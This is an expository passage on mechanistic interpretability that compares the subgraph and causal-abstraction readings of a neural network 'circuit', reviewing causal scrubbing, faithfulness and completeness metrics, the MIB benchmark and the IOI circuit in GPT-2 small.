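Suppose the hypothesis about the OR network is that A computes x1 AND x2 and B doesn't matter. If the reference input is (0, 1), A can take its value from any of the three inputs on which x1 AND x2 is 0, so it stays at 0. B takes its value from a random input, which a quarter of the time is (1, 1). This sets B to 1 and wrongly turns the output on. Across all four reference inputs, the output is right in 13 of 16 cases. If the hypothesis is instead that A and B both compute x1 AND x2, the output is always right. Scrubbing shows that B matters, although feeding zeros through B's connections left the outputs unchanged.

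Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. One hypothesis was that three attention heads pass the important information directly to the output. Two check that the sequence has as many opening as closing parentheses and starts with an opening one. The third checks that the nesting depth never falls below zero. To scrub the third head, a researcher replaces its output with the one it produces on another sequence that gives the same result on the depth check. The hypothesis thus specifies both a subgraph and the algorithm that the subgraph implements.

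But scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose replacement inputs. Geiger and colleagues point out that it never intervenes on the high-level model, so it doesn't establish which high-level intervention corresponds to which change in the network. They describe it with the same three-variable model that they use for subgraphs, with Z set to 1 whenever the network has been scrubbed. Scrubbing differs from ordinary circuit analysis in that the hypothesis determines which connections belong to the circuit, and the researcher also replaces the values travelling along those connections, which an ordinary subgraph test leaves unchanged.

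A hypothesis can therefore pass even if part of its algorithm is wrong. In the adding network, let m = (h1 + h2)/2 and d = (h1 − h2)/2, so that m equals x1 + x2, d equals x3, and y = m + 2d + h3. Redwood's method lets a researcher rewrite the graph this way. Under the hypothesis, m corresponds to S = X1 + X2, d corresponds to X3, and h3 is unimportant. The reference input is (1, 2, 3), which gives y = 9. Then m can come from (0, 3, 8), where the first two digits also add to 3, d can come from (7, 7, 3), and h3 can come from the random input (4, 1, 0), where it is 0. The scrubbed output is 3 + 2·3 + 0 = 9, as before.

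If the interpretation is Y = S + 5·X3 instead of Y = S + 2·X3, it gives 18 on (1, 2, 3), which is wrong, but its scrubbing score is the same. This is because the procedure uses the values of S and X3 to find replacement inputs and never computes Y. Comparing the two models' ordinary outputs would be enough to reject this version.

Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing tests "a weaker claim" than that an activation represents a variable. It tests only whether the network node and the matched node group the inputs in the same way. A hypothesis can also pass because its groups are too fine. If it says that m holds X1 and X2 separately, rather than their sum, only inputs with the same first two digits can replace each other, so the output can't change. A high score is therefore most informative when the hypothesis allows many replacements. Redwood suggests starting with a broad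 hypothesis that passes easily, then making it more specific while watching the score.

### An explanation in two parts

Another approach makes the two readings parts of one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as a pair (S, τ), where S is a circuit, meaning a subgraph with at least one path from input to output, and τ is a set of maps from the circuit's activations to the variables of an algorithm. For a network that recognises rectangles, S might contain modules that detect edges, modules that detect right angles, and a final component. The maps would link certain activations to "right angle here", and the algorithm would combine four right angles with an AND.

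The maps have to be *consistent*. If a is the activations that feed into one step, N is what the network does at that step, and F is the matching step of the algorithm, then

τ(N(a)) = F(τ(a))

so computing first and translating afterwards gives the same value as translating first and then computing. This condition resembles exact transformation, but it applies to one step at a time.

Méloux and colleagues describe two ways of finding both a location in the network and the algorithm implemented there. *Where-then-what* methods first look for a subgraph that reproduces the network's outputs and then interpret its parts. *What-then-where* methods start from a candidate algorithm and search the network's activations for its variables. Méloux and colleagues also find that many incompatible pairs of location and algorithm can pass these methods' tests.

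This view seems right to me as a description of what a full explanation contains.

However, the two parts don't automatically support each other. Take the subgraph of the OR network that keeps only A, and map A to the variable V = X1 AND X2. The subgraph makes no errors on the four inputs and the map is consistent at every step, so they pass the where-then-what tests. A what-then-where researcher looks for V in A by copying A's value between inputs in the whole network. The output then matches the algorithm on only 13 of 16 input pairs, so the same algorithm in the same unit fails the what-then-where tests.

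This is because the where-then-what tests compare the algorithm with the subgraph, and the subgraph's outputs with the network's, but never change A while B is still running.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses similar stages, but its formal definitions are broader than those in its glossary. It defines a circuit of a network on a task as a causal model with real-valued variables. One of these variables must be reachable from the input and equal the network's output on every task input. An *interpretation* is also a causal model, related to a circuit by causal abstraction, with an output error below some limit.

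These definitions unite the two readings partly by dropping the requirement that makes a circuit a part of the network, though. Formally, a circuit's variables don't have to come from the network. The rival model of the adding network, with T = X2 + 2·X3 and Y = X1 + T, counts as a circuit because T is real-valued and Y is right for all digits. But the network never computes T, and no alignment can recover it from the hidden layer. The model also counts as an interpretation of itself. The paper acknowledges that trivial circuits and trivial interpretations always exist, and its experiments use circuits that other researchers found in real models.

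The paper's practical use of this framework is more persuasive. It tests whether two networks share an algorithm without first working out what the algorithm is. The researchers change or ablate components outside each network's circuit, which gives new networks that should have the same interpretation. They then measure how well a linear map can turn one network's hidden activations into another's. The score, called *congruity*, is near 1 if variants of one network are no closer to their original than to the other network.

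They checked the method on a task with known answers, deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six transformers by hand, four that sort the numbers and two that count them, and made 100 variants of each. Different sorting algorithms had an average congruity of 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms. On the IOI task, average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies had also found different circuits in the two families.

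The method depends on the idea that ablating components outside the circuit leaves the interpretation unchanged. In the OR network, ablating B leaves the algorithm the same but moves V from the pair of units to A alone. The definition permits this because an implementation can use any alignment from a chosen class. High congruity is therefore evidence that two networks use similar algorithms, but not that the same components implement them.

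### Where the readings run together

Ayonrinde and Jaburi move between the two readings without saying so. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they say that a correspondence between a network and an understood high-level causal model can formally specify a circuit. They have constructive abstraction in mind, so this is the abstraction reading.

They then judge circuits by faithfulness, completeness and minimality, the criteria that Wang and colleagues developed for subgraphs, and offer ACDC as an algorithm for finding circuits that approximately meet them. ACDC returns a list of edges, without a high-level variable or a map from activations to values, so its output is not yet the kind of object specified at the start of the passage.

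ACDC can also return an incomplete circuit, because it only compares the circuit's outputs with those of the unmodified network. In the OR network, for example, it can return the subgraph that keeps only A, which fails the completeness test.

People who merge the two readings are probably taking a shortcut rather than confusing them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish *behavioural faithfulness*, which requires an explanation to produce the same outputs as the model, from *explanatory faithfulness*, which requires its intermediate steps to match the model's. They say that matching the outputs is not enough if the algorithms differ. By that standard, a list of edges needs an interpretation before anyone can assess its explanatory faithfulness.

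Recent statistical work also puts the two readings in one category. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) divides interpretability claims into two classes. The first covers claims that a simpler object, such as a hand-written causal model, a pruned network or a circuit treated as a reduced mechanism, preserves the causal behaviour of the original network. The second covers claims that a component or path affects a behaviour, as in activation patching. Asiaee places causal scrubbing near the boundary because its classification depends on which score the researcher reports.

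Putting pruned networks and hand-written models in one class is reasonable for this purpose because Asiaee applies the same test to both. The test requires a map between states and a map between interventions, and it compares the outcomes of matching interventions. For a pruned network, the state map keeps only the values of the remaining units. This is a stricter test than agreement on ordinary inputs, and it would detect the problem with keeping only A in the OR network.

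How clearly it would do so depends on how often the test swaps a unit. Suppose each test has probability p of replacing A's value with its value on another input. The pruned network and the full network disagree only when the swap takes place and x1 AND x2 is 1 on the first input but 0 on the other. This has probability 3p/16, so fidelity is about 98% with p = 0.1 and about 91% with p = 0.5. Asiaee treats a change in p as a change in the claim itself.

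High fidelity would still not show what A computes, because the pruned network contains A without describing it. A hand-written model with a variable for x1 AND x2 is a hypothesis about what A computes. Putting both models in one class hides this difference, although Asiaee's method doesn't depend on it.

### From a faithful subgraph to an algorithm

The common language makes a tempting argument available:

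1. Ablating everything outside a subgraph leaves the network's behaviour on a task intact.
2. This is true exactly when a certain high-level causal model is an exact transformation of the network.
3. If a high-level causal model is an exact transformation of a network, the network implements that model.
4. A high-level causal model that the network implements is the algorithm by which the network does the task.
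5. Therefore, anyone who has found the subgraph has found the algorithm by which the network does the task.

An experiment can establish the first premise, and the equivalence result gives the second. The third is open to dispute, but Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept it. The argument fails at the fourth premise, because the model that the equivalence provides has only an input, an output and a switch. The switch represents whether someone has cut the other connections, which is not a step in adding digits or choosing a name.

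The mistake is easy to miss because "a high-level causal model" can refer to the three-variable model in one sentence and to the researcher's preferred algorithm in the next. The eight edges establish the three-variable model for the adding network. If a researcher labels the diagram "adds x1 and x2, then adds twice x3", the label refers to the S model, which needs its own alignment and interchange interventions.

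None of these writers defends the whole argument, and Geiger and colleagues reject its conclusion in their remark about ablation. But readers can easily make the argument themselves when a paper defines circuits by causal abstraction and then reports a subgraph.

The best defence of uniting the two readings is that a shared notation is convenient, and using it doesn't imply that all abstractions are equally informative. Geiger and colleagues define a graded version of abstraction that covers interchange intervention accuracy, logit difference and KL divergence with one formula, which lets researchers compare methods that would otherwise be described in different terms. Expressing claims as causal models of different sizes also makes the differences between the claims explicit.

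The shared form also lets researchers calculate how many tests they need. Asiaee shows that both classes of claim reduce to estimating the average of a score between 0 and 1 over a stated set of inputs and interventions. By a standard bound, 738 randomly drawn tests are enough to estimate that average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, provided the number is fixed in advance. This applies whether the score measures how well the S model predicts swaps or how much of a behaviour returns when a researcher patches one attention head. Asiaee says that the two classes still "differ scientifically" despite this shared form.

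This defence works when a paper states its high-level model. Someone who writes that a circuit "is a causal abstraction of the network" should say whether the model's variables are a switch, raw activations or quantities such as x1 + x2. A researcher with 738 successful tests of the switch would have good evidence that the eight edges are enough for adding digits, but no evidence about which sum the network forms first.

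## What faithfulness scores measure and assume

Researchers who say they have found the circuit for a task usually support the claim with a faithfulness score. Let F(M) be the whole network's average score on the task, such as its average logit difference. Let F(C) be the average when only the subgraph C runs normally and the researcher ablates everything else. Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit by the gap between the two:

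raw gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

A gap of 0.5 can be small for one network and large for another, so later studies often normalise it. This takes a third number, F(∅), the average score when the researcher ablates the whole network:

f(C) = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Suppose the full network scores 3.0, the fully ablated network 0.5 and the subgraph 2.5. The raw gap between the full network and the subgraph is 0.5, and the normalised score is (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. Dividing 2.5 by 3.0 gives a similar 83%. If the fully ablated network scored 2.4, that ratio would still be 83%, but the normalised score would be 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17, because the network would get most of its score without the subgraph.

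The normalised score can be below 0 or above 1. In this example, a subgraph with a raw score of 4.0 gets 1.4, which can happen when it leaves out heads that push against the right answer. A subgraph with a raw score of 0 gets −0.2.

The choice of ablation also determines the baseline, F(∅). For IOI, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) takes replacement values from a prompt in which a third name replaces the second "John". The model then gives "John" and "Mary" about equal probability, so F(∅) is near 0. If the replacement prompt reversed the roles of the two names, F(∅) would be nearer −3.0, and a subgraph whose F was still 2.5 would have a faithfulness score of 5.5 / 6.0, or 0.92.

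### Errors that cancel

F(C) and F(M) are each averaged over many prompts before the formula compares them. Suppose the network scores 3 on each of two prompts, while a subgraph scores 6 on the first and 0 on the second. Both average 3, so the raw gap is 0 and the normalised score is exactly 1, even though the subgraph scores twice as high as the network on the first prompt and does not favour the right answer on the second.

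Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the IOI circuit on individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

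The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. If the network scores 1 and 5 on two prompts and the subgraph scores 2 and 3, the ratio of the averages is 2.5 / 3, or 83%. Taking the ratio for each prompt first gives 200% and 60%, which average 130%. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures for the same circuit by averaging the ratios. Averaging ratios also gives great weight to prompts on which the network barely prefers the right answer. If the network scores 0.01 and the subgraph scores 2, the ratio is 20,000%, and such prompts probably produce the extreme values.

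A simple remedy is to measure the gap on each prompt before averaging. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that averages |s(M) − s(C)| or its square, where s is the score on one prompt. For the subgraph that scored 6 and 0, these averages are 3 and 9 instead of 0. KL divergence also can't cancel between prompts, because it is never negative.

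Errors can also cancel within a single prompt. Suppose three heads add 3, 1 and −1 to the logit difference, for a total of 3. A subgraph with only the first head also has a logit difference of 3, so comparing the two totals doesn't reveal that the subgraph omits one head that raises the logit difference and another that lowers it.

### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit might still leave out parts the network uses, so Wang and colleagues defined two further criteria. In the formulas, K is a set of nodes that the researcher removes, and C \ K means C without K.

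- Completeness: for every K inside C, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small.
- Minimality: for every node v in C, there is some K inside C \ {v} for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

Completeness requires the subgraph and the network to still agree after the same set of components, K, is ablated in both. Faithfulness is the special case in which K is empty. Wang and colleagues explain completeness with a network that runs two identical circuits in parallel and combines their results with an OR. The OR network from earlier sections has this structure (A and B both compute x1 AND x2, and y = A OR B).

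The table gives the output on the input (1, 1) under zero ablation.

| Nodes removed | Subgraph with A only | Subgraph with A and B | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | not in the subgraph | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | not in the subgraph | 0 | 0 |

The subgraph with only A is perfectly faithful, but it fails completeness when the researcher removes A, because B keeps the network's output at 1. The subgraph with both units passes the test in every row.

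The definition of minimality includes the set K for a similar reason. Removing either A or B alone from the subgraph with both units changes nothing, so testing one unit at a time would suggest that both are dispensable. But if the researcher removes B first, removing A takes the output from 1 to 0. The same is true in the reverse order, so each unit counts as necessary.

Completeness doesn't solve the problem of the three heads that add 3, 1 and −1. The set K contains only nodes from the subgraph, so the two omitted heads stay in the network throughout the test and keep cancelling each other.

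Testing completeness also takes a lot of computation. A subgraph of 20 nodes has 1,048,576 subsets, so researchers have to sample them. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and a greedy search for damaging combinations, and only the greedy search found large gaps for their circuit. Hanna and colleagues wanted to show that their circuits were complete but thought it unclear how to choose sensible ablations for the test. They expect many circuits to reach a given level of faithfulness, but relatively few to be both faithful and complete. In the OR network, for example, A alone and B alone are both faithful, but only the pair is complete.

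Shi and colleagues avoided searching through subsets by turning similar ideas into three statistical tests. Their *equivalence* test counts how often the circuit outscores the full network, which should be about half the time if the two perform equally well. Their *independence* test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores are statistically related to the full network's. If they are, some of the mechanism must lie outside the circuit. Their *minimality* test removes one edge at a time and compares the effect with the effect of removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

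Shi and colleagues applied the three tests to six published circuits. Two were in tiny transformers that researchers had built from a known program, and both passed all three. The other four were in trained models. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed none. Shi and colleagues still describe all four as far from random. For two of the circuits, they could remove 20% of the edges with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

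The tests can also be misleading. The subgraph that scores 6 and 0 against the network's 3 and 3 wins once and loses once, so it passes the equivalence test even though neither score matches the network's. In a larger network containing A and B, the one-edge minimality test would classify the edges of both units as unnecessary. The independence test does better because it would detect that B still reproduces the network's output exactly after A is removed.

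### Why the scores need a remainder

All of these scores assume that the circuit is part of the network. To compute F(C), a researcher ablates everything in the network outside C. To test completeness, they remove the same nodes from the circuit and from the full network, so the circuit's nodes must also be nodes of the network. To test independence, they remove the circuit and run the rest of the network.

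A high-level causal model does not meet this assumption. In the S model of the adding network (S = X1 + X2 and Y = S + 2·X3), S isn't one of the network's units, so "everything except S" isn't a set of units that can be ablated, and F(M \ {S}) is undefined.

A researcher could skip the ablation and compare the S model's outputs with the network's. They match on every digit input, but so do the rival T model's. This comparison measures how accurately a model predicts the network's outputs, without examining anything inside the network.

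It is better to use the alignment. The average of the hidden units h1 and h2 carries S, and half their difference carries x3, so the researcher could keep the average and ablate the rest of the hidden layer. With replacement values from (4, 1, 0), the network then outputs 3 on (1, 2, 3) instead of 9. This doesn't count against the S model, which doesn't require S to carry x3. If the researcher keeps both directions, the output is 9 whichever algorithm they had in mind. The score describes a region of the hidden layer and does not depend on what anyone says the region computes.

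Geiger and colleagues can restate faithfulness as a claim about a high-level model with a switch. But the switch represents cutting the connections outside the subgraph, so the restated claim still depends on those connections.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) instead assumes an algorithm that predicts the effects of swaps, because it is the share of swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, gives the example of a model that adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If a researcher runs the model on 17 + 25 but sets the carry to its value from 30 + 47, the algorithm predicts the answer 32 instead of 42, a prediction that a list of edges sufficient for addition does not contain.

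A researcher can get predictions from a subgraph by running it as a small network, as Asiaee does for pruned networks. Each node in the subgraph then serves as its own high-level variable. Completeness is close to this kind of test because it compares how the subgraph and the network respond to the same internal change. This is why completeness and IIA both reveal the problem with the OR subgraph that keeps only A, while plain faithfulness doesn't. But completeness doesn't show what A computes.

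IIA can be informative even when no units lie outside the aligned set. If V = X1 AND X2 is aligned with A and B together, which make up the whole hidden layer, the IIA is 100%, and that score is meaningful. The same units also have perfect faithfulness, but only because there are no other units to ablate.

### What replaces the ablated parts

Since the remainder is always present in a faithfulness test, its replacement values affect the result. Miller and colleagues listed six choices that go into such a test:

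- how finely to divide the network;
- whether to replace nodes, edges or whole paths;
- which values to put in;
- which token positions to change;
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one;
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

They then varied the test for the IOI circuit, whose published score is 87%. Using values from single prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's specified positions. Sentences with the names in the order B, A, B, A scored higher than those in the order A, B, B, A. Using more prompts to compute the averages also raised the score. The version of the test closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, which ablates edges at specific positions, had a median score well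 above 100%. Scores also depended on the prompts in more recent work by Rai and colleagues, who found IOI circuits in GPT-2 on one variant of the task, tested them on the same variant or another, and reported scores from −0.85 to 0.42.

Some of this sensitivity is legitimate. One of the small transformers built from known programs computes, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads reads the input directly but uses only the position information, which is the same for every prompt. Replacing the edge from the input to this head with its value on another prompt therefore changes nothing, and the edge is left out of the circuit. Replacing the edge with zero removes the position information and makes the model fail, so under this test the edge belongs in the circuit.

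Conmy and colleagues tested three search methods against the circuit that is correct under zero ablation, but the methods used values from other prompts, or approximations to them. None recovered the circuit fully. Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to match the values the methods used and adapted two of the methods to work on edges. All three then recovered it perfectly. For IOI, they suggest zero ablation for researchers who want to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for those who only want to know how the model picks the right name.

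A faithfulness score can depend on how many prompts are averaged and on whether averaging comes before or after dividing. This dependence is harder to defend because these choices don't correspond to different questions about the network, so a score that changes with them partly measures the procedure.

The problem persists with newer methods and larger models. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) report two versions of the normalised score in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which describes the CircuitKIT software. The patching score is computed with the parts outside the circuit set to their values on a corrupted prompt, and the ablation score with those parts set to zero. They ran the same search method (EAP-IG) on two tasks in six models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. All 12 patching scores were at least 0.91, while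 the ablation scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. For IOI in Gemma 2 2B, the patching score was 1.00 and the ablation score was 0.24.

The disagreement was worse for a refusal circuit in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. By the patching score, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference between how the model treats harmful and harmless requests, but its ablation score was −2.61. With the rest of the model zeroed, the circuit leaned towards complying with harmful requests more strongly than the full model does with harmless ones. Anyone who relied on the 85% when moving or editing the refusal mechanism would get unexpected results.

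Seth and colleagues also checked whether faithfulness predicts how much accuracy a model keeps when engineers shrink it. For each of ten ranking methods, they deleted the 30% of a three-billion-parameter Llama model that the method ranked lowest, then measured the model's accuracy on yes/no questions. Methods with higher patching scores tended to preserve *less* accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.78), though they caution that this result comes from one model and one task. When they lowered numerical precision instead, the patching score predicted very little, but the ablation score predicted how much accuracy survived (a correlation of 0.73). This makes sense because zeroing parts and rounding their values both do damage that swapping in values from another prompt does not.

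### Similar scores from different parts

Before 2024, researchers often judged a search method by how many parts its circuit shared with one found by hand. Hanna and colleagues tested whether overlap can stand in for faithfulness. For each of nine tasks in GPT-2 small, they chose the smallest circuit with a normalised score of at least 0.85. They then measured the overlap between every pair of circuits (the number of parts they share divided by the number in at least one of them) and ran each circuit on the other tasks.

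Overlap and cross-task faithfulness were strongly correlated, at 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges, but much of the correlation came from pairs of circuits that shared almost nothing or almost everything. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a category, as in "diamonds, and other gems", had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it.

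It also matters which parts two circuits share. If a signal travels through a chain of ten connections, cutting one leaves a 90% overlap with the original chain but stops the signal. Hanna and colleagues saw something similar when they used plain attribution patching to find a circuit for subject-verb agreement. The method included many heads but left out their inputs. Once the researchers removed these disconnected parts, nothing remained of the circuits with 100 or 200 edges.

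CircuitKIT reports the opposite case, in which circuits are faithful but don't match the published one. Seth and colleagues ran six search methods on IOI in GPT-2 small and compared each method's 15 top-ranked components with 15 attention heads from the published circuit.

| Method | How it searches | Patching score | Ablation score | Published heads in the top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Gradient at one point | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
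| EAP-IG | Gradients averaged along a straight path | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | Gradients averaged along an adaptive path | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| CD-T | Splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |
| IBCircuit | Learns a mask | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| ACDC | Tests edges one at a time | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |

The three EAP methods have identical patching scores and miss five or six of the published heads. CD-T scores high on both tests but finds none of the published heads, so a reader could not tell from its faithfulness scores alone that it had picked such different components.

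The comparison is weaker evidence for rival circuits than it looks. The overlap column counts only the top 15 components, but the scores come from the whole selected circuit, which may include more of the published heads further down the ranking. Twelve of CD-T's top 15 components are MLPs, which can't match a list that contains only attention heads. The results also come from a single random seed, and ACDC did poorly partly because its set of edges was forced into a fixed number of nodes. Even so, a high faithfulness score clearly doesn't identify only one set of parts.

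This is a real disagreement on the subgraph reading, because different sets of components are different circuits. It may not be one on the abstraction reading, since different components can carry out the same algorithm. We can't tell from the scores or the overlap whether they do.

### Two tracks in one benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark evaluates the two kinds of claim in separate tracks. In the *circuit localisation* track, researchers submit subgraphs, and a subgraph is good if interventions outside it barely change the model's answers. In the *causal variable localisation* track, researchers start with an algorithm and submit an alignment between one of its variables and features of the model. The alignment is good if intervening on those features has the same effect as intervening on the variable.

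The circuit track uses the normalised faithfulness score f, but scores a method over many circuit sizes instead of judging one circuit. If C_k is the circuit that the method finds when it may keep a proportion k of the edges, then

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1

The benchmark estimates both areas from ten circuit sizes, between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) means that the circuits do the task well, and a low CMD (circuit-model distance) means that they behave like the model. If a method's circuits scored 1.4 at nearly every size, its CPR would be about 1.4 and its CMD about 0.4. If they scored 0.6 instead, the CPR would fall to about 0.6 and the CMD would stay at about 0.4. Mueller and colleagues separated the two measures because earlier studies had used "faithfulness" for both properties.

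EAP-IG was the best method overall in the benchmark's first results. Its CMD for IOI was close to 0 in all four models, as in the later competition, compared with about 0.7 for random edges. It did worse on harder tasks, with a CMD of 0.22 on the difficult science questions in Llama 3.1. Scoring whole nodes was consistently worse than scoring edges. Patching each edge exactly gave mixed results, with a CMD for IOI of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen 2.5.

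A small CMD value can be misleading because the integral gives large circuits most of the weight. A method would still get about 0.03 if its circuits did nothing with up to 2% of the edges and matched the model perfectly with 5% or more. Yet a person has some hope of understanding only the circuits with fewer than 2% of the edges.

The variable track uses IIA for most tasks, and only on examples that the model answers correctly. For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the activations, was the best method overall. In Gemma 2, its average accuracy across layers was 95% for the letter and 79% for the position, and its best layer reached 96% for the position. Swapping the entire activation vector also reached 100% for the letter in the best layer,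 as expected, since a late enough vector contains the answer, but it reached only 69% for the position. Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-express an activation as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Their features did no better than ordinary neurons.

The carry in two-digit addition was much harder to find. DAS averaged 52% across layers in Llama 3.1, with 66% at the best layer, and 31% in Gemma 2. The correct answer always changes in half of the test pairs and changes about half the time in the rest, so an alignment that did nothing would score about 25%. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as no better than chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama.

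In the circuit track, EAP-IG's CMD for the same Llama model on arithmetic is nearly perfect, rounding to 0.00. For the area to be that small, circuits with 5% of the edges must come close to the full model's behaviour. Researchers therefore have a good idea of which parts of Llama 3.1 are enough for arithmetic, but little evidence that those parts carry the one when adding. The model may add numbers in some other way, or it may store the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate. Testing another algorithm for addition would give a new IIA but would not change the CMD.

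## What the IOI circuit claims under each reading

Researchers often test ideas about circuits on the one for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues, who discovered it, made both kinds of claim about it. They listed 26 attention heads that together do most of the task, and they described an algorithm that they say the heads implement.

### The task and the algorithm

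In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S). The two mentions of John are S1 and S2, and END is the last token before the prediction. Wang and colleagues filled 15 templates, in which either name can come first, with common first names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56. The indirect object's average probability was 49%. The circuit is meant to explain how the model chooses between the two names, not why it produces a name at all.

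The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

### Twenty-six heads in seven classes

Head 9.6 is number 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero. The circuit contains these heads:

| Class | Heads | Position where they act | What they attend to | Proposed job |
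|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after S1 | S1 | Copy information about S1 to the next position |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it came before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | Token after S1 | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | Turn the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name |
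| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | Mostly the IO | Raise the score of the name they attend to |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | Mostly the IO | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Varies | Take over when the Name Mover Heads are missing |

The 26 heads make up 18% of the model's 144. Each head belongs to the circuit only at the token position in the table, so Wang and colleagues also count pairs of a head and a position, and the circuit contains 1.1% of these. In another version of the abstract, they give 28 heads.

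Path patching first led Wang and colleagues to heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which raise the logit difference directly and give the indirect object an average of 0.59 of their attention. To check that these heads copy what they attend to, the researchers passed the network's state at a name's position through each head's weights and read off which tokens the result favoured. For all three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Path patching also found the two heads that lower the score of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these two heads make the model's predictions less confident, which limits its loss when it is wrong.

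They then had to explain why the Name Mover Heads attend to Mary and not to John. A head's query helps determine where it attends, so they patched the paths from earlier heads into the Name Mover Heads' queries. Patching the paths from four of these earlier heads, the S-Inhibition Heads, moved attention from the indirect object towards S1.

The S-Inhibition Heads attend mainly to S2 and little to S1, so information about S1 has to reach S2 first. Duplicate Token Heads attend from S2 to S1. Induction Heads attend from S2 to the token after S1 ("went" in the example), where the Previous Token Heads have written information about S1. An induction head normally raises the score of the token that followed the earlier copy. In this circuit, its output instead serves as a pointer to S1, but Wang and colleagues did not work out how. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have less clear-cut attention patterns,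 so the evidence for their labels is weaker.

The researchers found the Backup Name Mover Heads unexpectedly, when they knocked out all three Name Mover Heads to check that they hadn't missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They kept the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the knockout, using a 2% cutoff that they describe as arbitrary. Four of these heads behave much like Name Mover Heads, but the other four behave differently. For example, two attend equally to both names, and one attends to S2 and lowers that name's score.

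Some of the labels also fit the heads' behaviour outside IOI sentences. On random tokens repeated in the same order, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token more than any other heads do, and 5.5 and 6.9 are among the five strongest induction heads. Head 0.10 doesn't stand out in the equivalent test for duplicate tokens.

### How well the 26 heads do the task

When every head outside the circuit is mean-ablated, the logit difference is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which gives the published faithfulness score of 87%. The MLPs still run in this test. Knocking out all the MLPs after the first one lowers the full model's logit difference to −1.1, so it gives the wrong name a higher logit. The circuit's 26 heads are therefore enough only together with MLPs whose role Wang and colleagues left for later work.

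"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a simpler circuit with 13 heads, which leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and the three heads with less clear attention patterns. Its gap from the full model is only 0.1, smaller than that of the 26-head circuit, so faithfulness alone would favour the simpler circuit.

The other 13 heads are included for completeness. When the researchers removed whole classes of heads, the full model often kept working while the simpler circuit failed. The 26-head circuit stayed close to the model in these tests, but a greedy search for damaging combinations of heads found gaps between the two of up to 3.09, nearly the whole logit difference. It found gaps of similar size for the simpler circuit. One of the damaging combinations contains 2.2, 4.11, 5.5 and 10.7, which come from three different classes, so it is hard to tell from it what the circuit lacks.

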